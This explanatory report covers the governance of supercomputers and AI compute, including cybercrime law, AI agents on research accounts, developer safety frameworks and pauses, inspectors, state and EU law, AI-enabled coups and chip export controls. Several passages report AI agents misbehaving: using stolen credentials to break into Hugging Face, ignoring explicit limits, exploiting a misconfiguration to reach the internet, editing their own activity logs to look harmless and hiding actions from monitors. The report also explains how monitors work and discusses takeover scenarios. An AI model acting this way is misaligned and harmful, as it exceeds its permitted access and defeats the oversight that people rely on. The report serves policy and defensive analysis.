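Other countries define unauthorised computer use differently. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer to gain access that you know is unauthorised. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who access a computer without permission or who "exceed authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database hadn't exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper reason.

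Under that reading, a scientist who breaks into another project's files commits a crime, but one who mines cryptocurrency with their own allocation may not have broken this law. A prosecutor might try another charge, such as fraud, and the centre could close the account and the employer could dismiss the scientist. The risk of losing their career probably deters most researchers more than the risk of prosecution.

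Criminal law has done less against outsiders, who may be in another country and hard to identify. Even a successful prosecution would come long after the damage. RIKEN has briefed two Japanese police forces about Fugaku.

### When the user is an AI agent

An AI agent launched by a scientist with valid credentials would pass the early checks, because reviewers have already approved the scientist's project and the centre has already verified the scientist's identity. The scheduler treats the agent's commands as the scientist's own.

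Multi-factor login is a better obstacle, but it is inconvenient for anyone who wants an agent to work overnight. If nobody is awake to enter a code or passphrase, the easy solution is to give the agent a key that needs neither. More than half of the keys stolen from Fugaku were already like this. A centre that welcomes agents without offering a safer way to log in could end up with many more such keys.

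An agent that runs under a scientist's account can usually read whatever the scientist can, which may include private keys and a list of the other machines they open. In 2020, intruders had to steal an account before they could exploit those files, but an agent would already have access to them. OpenAI's agents have already used exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face, which shows that a model can recognise a useful login and try it.

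Scheduler limits won't stop an agent that keeps submitting new jobs. Usage accounting is more helpful, because a project that has used up its allocation can't run more jobs. The centre could give the agent a small allocation separate from the scientist's. A fault like the one at Kyushu would remove that limit without anyone noticing.

Agents make monitoring harder. Security staff often look for a login from an unfamiliar country or activity at three in the morning. An agent working from the right account on the right network may show no such signs, and any night work may be part of its task. Staff would have to compare its actions with that task, as ROME's developers did.

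They would also need to act quickly. RIKEN took about 12 hours to close Fugaku once it had confirmed the break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra took a few hours longer than that to get through the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network. No security team was watching that network, but the result suggests that a centre can't count on having several days to respond.

The logs need protection from tampering. The intruders of 2020 probably had a tool for altering them, and an agent in the UK institute's runs edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. A centre can copy every log to a machine in the management zone that ordinary accounts can't reach. This would also help against human intruders, as long as the zones are truly separate.

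Criminal law is poorly suited to controlling AI agents. No court can fine or imprison an agent, and the British offence of unauthorised access requires a person to have known that the access was unauthorised. A scientist whose agent broke into another project without being asked would probably not have known. Employers and centres could still discipline the scientist for carelessness, which would give people a reason to supervise their agents but would not directly affect the agents.

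For these reasons, an agent needs its own account instead of sharing the scientist's. The centre could limit that account to the files, programs and network addresses the task requires, and keep private keys for other machines out of its reach. The account would still carry the scientist's name, so someone would be responsible for it. If the agent went wrong, staff could close its account without locking the scientist out. They would also have to cancel its jobs, because at Fugaku and Hokkaido, jobs kept running after staff had shut the users out.

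## What restrains the companies and governments that own these machines?

The owner of a computing centre sets its login checks and job limits, so these don't bind the owner. Owners can instead be restrained by promises they have published, outside inspectors they have agreed to let in, a few new laws, and objections from rivals, employees and voters. So far the promises seem to have stopped more work than the laws have, though a company can rewrite its promises.

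### Who owns the computing power?

Governments and universities used to own most large AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies held less than 40% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The true shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's count, their share was 63% in early 2024.

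OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its estimates for December 2025 count computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip:

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
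| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

A cloud company could restrain a customer by cutting off its service. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and few cloud companies would turn away that much money over a risk to other people. In practice, the restraints have to apply to the developer, which decides what the machines run.

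About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to serving users. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model therefore comes too late to govern much of this computing.

### How a test result leads to a safeguard

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they promise precautions once a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It focuses on "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

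The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that the result reflects what it can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold called High or a more serious one called Critical.
3. Staff write a second report on how the harm could come about, what would block each route, and how well the blocks work.
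4. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, since an intruder could steal it or it could do damage from inside the company. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

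The framework also applies to some agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially increase what AI can do. This is important for addressing risks that arise before release.

#### Astra crosses the line

OpenAI first used the Critical rules in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had broken out of a well-protected web browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

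The designation came with three main safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it refused 91.5% of them in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop actions that look unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these monitors may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

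OpenAI then tested Astra on a copy of the situation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave the model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself and designed it around a failure it already knew about. A model could pass and still misbehave in situations the test didn't cover.

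The framework clearly influenced what OpenAI did, but it also shows how much leeway a company has when it enforces its own rule. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with a possibly Critical model already in training, it was still promising the update. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. Whether any of this broke the rule to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, which is also for OpenAI to decide.

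### The pauses, and the pull of competition

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first of the company's pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was about to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test that used tools.

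In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. In the most serious cases, staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be much faster than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company under pressure would save a lot of money by cutting it.

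In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, commits the company to a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

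Anthropic also slowed down. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, it reported halting outside hacking tests and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident.

Yet Anthropic had weakened its formal promise to do this kind of thing only months earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning has some merit. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may reach dangerous abilities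 first. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none will stop.

OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more cautious than the rival. These conditions are better than a bare exemption, though being more cautious than a very careless rival is a low standard.

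Both companies now want shared rules, which would remove the penalty for going first. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing a limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

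So the pauses show that a company will sometimes give up time and money for safety. They are weaker evidence about whether a company will pause next time, because these companies paused just after embarrassing incidents, while the public was watching.

### Inspectors on the inside

Outside experts used to test models mostly in their final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An inspector who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every machine or whether anyone reads the alerts.

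In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data or details of how a model is built, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal.

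Those strong terms apply only to METR. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI sets the limits of their access, but they may publicly explain what those limits are. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that this is not the employee-like access Altman promised. He seems right, because an employee's access isn't limited to an agreed project.

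Even with limited access, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its safeguards for released products, but the groups had not verified the repairs, The Straits Times reports.

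Even an inspector with a laptop and a desk can only observe and publish findings. Publishing can put pressure on a company that needs customers, investors and staff, but it would have much less effect on an owner who no longer cared what the public thought. Companies can presumably also end inspection arrangements that they entered voluntarily.

### A one-page accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

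This is a sensible arrangement, similar to the way companies check their accounts, but company accounts are backed by a body of law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The companies that signed the AI accord agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor checked the right things, because the companies are also writing the standards.

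Two kinds of existing law could affect these promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, and a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have might be guilty of deception. Competition law could instead discourage companies from cooperating, because competitors who agree to make less of something look a lot like a cartel, whatever their motive. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

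### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. El Capitan would need about 64 days to perform that many operations at its TOP500 speed. Colossus 2 could do it in a little over three hours at 40% of its peak speed, although its operations are less precise.

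The developer of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that fails to do this up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

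California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers. It counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, whereas OpenAI's framework sets the threshold in the thousands.

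New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act has the same revenue threshold as California's law, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits of developers from 2028. Until then, the state laws rely mostly on what companies report about themselves.

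The maximum fines vary widely. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. The state fines wouldn't deter a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, although the publicity around a prosecution might.

#### Models that never leave the building

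A law that covers only products on sale might not apply at all to a case like the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

The European Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market. Developers of those models must also consider risks that arise during development. But an explanatory passage in the Act excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research model qualifies for this exclusion. If the model had attacked another company's servers, the Commission would have grounds to disagree.

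California's law goes further in covering how developers use their own models internally. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Amendments brought New York's Act close to California's law, so it should cover internal use in much the same way. An Illinois auditor checking whether a developer follows its published framework could also examine internal use.

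California's incident reporting rules also have a gap. Their definition of a critical safety incident largely depends on death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, so a lawyer could plausibly argue that the developer had no duty to report the break-in.

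OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets California's law and the European code of practice. It covers loss of control, incident response, security and advice from outside experts. OpenAI says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. If so, the law hasn't made the company change much.

Amodei also thinks the laws are too weak, although his company supported all three state bills. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and government approval similar to aircraft certification. Several bills in Congress would add federal requirements, including one that would grant emergency powers over internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bills' scope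 and timing as uncertain.

### Who watches El Capitan?

None of the four laws restrains the use of El Capitan for nuclear weapons work. The state laws regulate companies that develop frontier AI, and the European Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The people who oversee American nuclear weapons also oversee El Capitan.

Congress has the most direct power, because it decides each year how much money the NNSA receives and which warhead programmes the agency may pursue. A joint council of the defence and energy departments sets the requirements for the weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, can examine how the laboratories spend their money and protect their computers, and so can the Energy Department's inspector general.

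Experts separately check the technical results. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must report to the government on whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume underground tests. Federal law requires them to use red teams of experts to challenge those assessments. If a scientist at Livermore trusted a flawed simulation, a red team could catch the error.

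This system is good at catching mistakes, waste and unauthorised use, but it does not require an outsider to judge whether the work should happen. The officials who check El Capitan's results belong to the same weapons programme, and secrecy rules keep most of the evidence from voters. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would not help much, since it prohibits nuclear explosions but not simulations of them. The United States has signed it but not ratified it, and it has never come into force. International inspectors don't visit American weapons laboratories to check how their computers are used.

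Elections, courts and a legislature may be enough to restrain a government that answers to them. Russia and China also use supercomputers for secret military research, but fewer people there are in a position to object.

### Could an owner use AI to seize power?

All of these restraints depend on people who can refuse, leak, sue or vote. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group do without such people. Its premise, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power. They need soldiers and civil servants. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

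The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways in which such systems would make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A general who expects his officers to disobey an illegal order would have less to fear if software did the officers' jobs.
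- Someone could build in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. If a government then bought the model for its army or police, it would be installing a system that served someone else.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gather power before anyone could match them.

On this account, the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Established democracies would also be at risk. The numbers are at least possible, since on the rough assumptions of the earlier calculation, the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could run several million agents.

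A coup needs physical force, which for now mostly means people, since AI agents can't occupy a building. This is a much greater obstacle for a company executive than for a head of state. The executive commands no armed force and would have to recruit, deceive or replace one. A head of state already has an army, and so needs AI less for soldiering than for the planning, surveillance and administration that reluctant officials might refuse to do.

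Any plotter would also face rivals with comparable machines, since OpenAI used only about 28% of the computing power that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. That protection would shrink if one developer's internal models moved far ahead of everyone else's, and outsiders might not know. This is a good reason to have inspectors inside the companies well before models are released.

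The risk that AI agents would disobey might deter a cautious person from using them to stage a coup. OpenAI's agents ignored explicit limits in a routine test, so a plotter who relied on their successors would be taking an enormous gamble. But ambitious people have taken worse gambles, and everyone else would suffer the consequences. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. The commenter is disagreeing with people who find it reassuring that a successful human coup would at least prove that AI does what it is told.

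The Hugging Face attack is a more worrying comparison, because none of the agents that joined it is known to have alerted a human. It would be hard to get hundreds of people to join a plot without one of them revealing it.

The argument is still speculative and doesn't establish how likely a coup is. It depends on systems far more capable than today's and on institutions that adopt them without enough care. But the precautions that Davidson and colleagues recommend are mostly worth taking anyway. They want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. These audits would be difficult, because a model with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly until the person it served needed its help.

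For governments, they recommend clear principles for official use of AI, closer oversight of the leading developers, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers can help even if nobody finds the hidden loyalty. If the army, the police and the tax office all used different companies' models, a plotter who had corrupted one model would still have to deal with the others.

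## Who may buy or rent this much computing power, and can the chips enforce it?

A government that can't monitor how people use a supercomputer can still try to control who gets one. The United States requires a licence to send advanced chips to certain countries and buyers, and since November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent them abroad. These rules depend on paperwork and investigations, and the chips themselves enforce almost nothing yet. Congress may soon require a way to track their location.

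### Why governments control the chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, for four reasons. It can be detected, because a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can pass the file on. Computing power can be measured, so a regulator can set a numerical limit and check it. It also comes from very few suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns.

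The first of these reasons weakens as the machine gets smaller. Satellite images can reveal a site as large as Colossus 2, but 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw only about one megawatt, roughly a thousandth of that site's capacity, and could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing unregulated, partly to protect privacy, and they accept that small specialised models with dangerous abilities will probably need other controls.

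### What American law means by a supercomputer

The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, define a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflop/s on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflop/s on 32-bit numbers, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That space would hold about 400 racks. A petaflop/s is a thousandth of an exaflop/s, so El Capitan's test speed is about 18 times the 64-bit threshold. Around 1,500 H100s would reach that threshold in their fastest 64-bit mode.

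The definition matters because of an end-use rule, which depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. Exporters need a licence for many chips and computers, including some they could otherwise sell freely, if they know the goods will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Export law treats an exporter who deliberately avoids finding out as if they knew, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out.

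The end-use rule dates from October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, also began restricting AI chips by performance. A year later, BIS extended the chip restrictions to less powerful chips and to 43 countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

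The US government had already tried to limit the power of a single supercomputer. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest in 2013 using Intel chips. In 2015 the Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to supply more chips for an upgrade. It also put four Chinese institutions on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. One was the Tianjin centre whose files a hacker claimed to be selling in 2026. The department's stated reason was that it believed China was using Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine in work on nuclear explosives.

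The refusal delayed the upgrade but encouraged China to make its own chips. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500, and Tianhe-2's operators later fitted Chinese accelerators that nearly doubled its speed. China may find it harder to get around the newer controls with its own chips, because its AI companies would need millions of them, while a state can make the tens of thousands needed for one prestigious machine at almost any price.

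### Approved for China, but not shipped

Nvidia's H200 chip is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, and it is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25% of the revenue, The Business Times reports.

Licensing limits who can buy chips only to the extent that officials refuse licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If each chip matched an H100, together they would provide about half the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

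None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since said it stopped selling H200s to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the company still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

### Renting a chip in another country

A company can train a model on chips it doesn't own, even if they are in another country. In a January 2025 discussion, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described Chinese companies renting AI chips from American cloud providers and from new data centres in countries such as Malaysia. As the US tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips may have gone on to China illegally, but it appeared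 to be lawful to rent Chinese companies the computing power of chips that stayed outside China.

BIS released a rule in mid-November 2026 that took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

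A company that wants to send restricted chips to a foreign data centre now has to do roughly the following:

1. It finds out who the data centre's customers are and who ultimately owns or controls them.
2. It adds up the computing power that the data centre will provide to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP, the supplier needs a licence.
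3. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, the supplier is in trouble anyway. The law then presumes that it knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

A data centre that starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company needs a licence, even for chips it has already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already renting above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

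The rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if someone files a report, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that a chip does nothing else.

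Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Shipments to recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter reports them every month. Holland & Knight add that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

#### How much can someone do below the limit?

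*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s. That is far fewer chips than a site like Colossus 2 has, but enough to be useful.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia adapted for China. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting them would now require a licence. But the limit would slow such a developer down without stopping it. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and a company that rented 750 similar chips, just under the limit, could do the same amount of work in about five months instead of two. It would also need chips for the experiments before the final training run, which are not included in DeepSeek's figure.

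The limit is even less of an obstacle to someone who already has a trained model. By the earlier calculation, 750 chips could run several thousand AI agents, far more than took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Independent agents also don't need to share a cluster, so a customer could apparently rent several hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres without reaching the limit at any of them.

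The new rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. That rule would have required a licence to send the weights of some advanced models abroad. It exempted published weights, so it would not have affected a model like V3, which anyone can download.

#### Was renting already illegal?

BIS claims that much of the renting was already illegal before November. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now interprets that phrase to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power, and tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

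This reading is surprising because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. A company facing a penalty would certainly argue in court that BIS had no reason to support the bill if it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements contestable. The rule is in force, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

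### Megaspeed and the limits of a blacklist

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, is a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese games business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

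American investigators opened a case in 2024. According to a government statement described in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), they asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

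BIS now refuses licence applications for the listed companies by default. But Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any happened. Megaspeed denies the allegations.

The listing may not cover chips made outside the US, where most advanced AI chips are manufactured. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the US National Security Council, said it has "ZERO effect" because BIS left out a provision that extends American rules to products made abroad, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). He seems to overstate the problem, because BIS has a separate rule that covers foreign-made AI chips, and the November rule requires a licence to send restricted chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, where all seven companies are. But BIS considers those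 licences case by case, without a presumption of refusal, so the omission could still help Megaspeed. The listing also doesn't take away anything the company already has.

### The bills in Congress

The Megaspeed affair gave new support to bills that would write chip controls into law, so that a president couldn't trade them away in a negotiation. Supporters plan to attach the bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026. The final text had not yet come out, and the defence bill still had to pass.

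The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as powerful as Blackwell to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make it permanent. The bill also covers remote access, which would help settle whether BIS has the authority it claims.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. An operator could satisfy a weak inventory rule by submitting a list of serial numbers, whereas a good tracking system would check whether the list was true.

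The MATCH Act would restrict which chipmaking machines ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China, after a period in which the US tries to persuade its allies to adopt the same limits. An earlier version would have banned the companies from servicing some of the machines they had already sold. Eastland reports that they would now need permission.

### Who is the customer?

Banks have to check who their customers are, and American officials have wanted cloud companies to do the same. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft such a rule in January 2021, the day before he left office, and the department published a proposal three years later. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to check that the customer was real. They would also have had to report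 foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden order behind the reports on AI training. The 2026 rental rule brings back some of the checking by requiring chip suppliers to ask about the customers of foreign data centres. Because the rule applies to exports, it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, a customer the 2024 proposal would have identified.

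These checks are also designed to find out where a customer comes from, but a dangerous customer could come from anywhere. A shell company with a respectable address or a criminal with a clean record might pass. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a machine that someone else had rented from Modal, so even a perfect identity check on that person would have made no difference.

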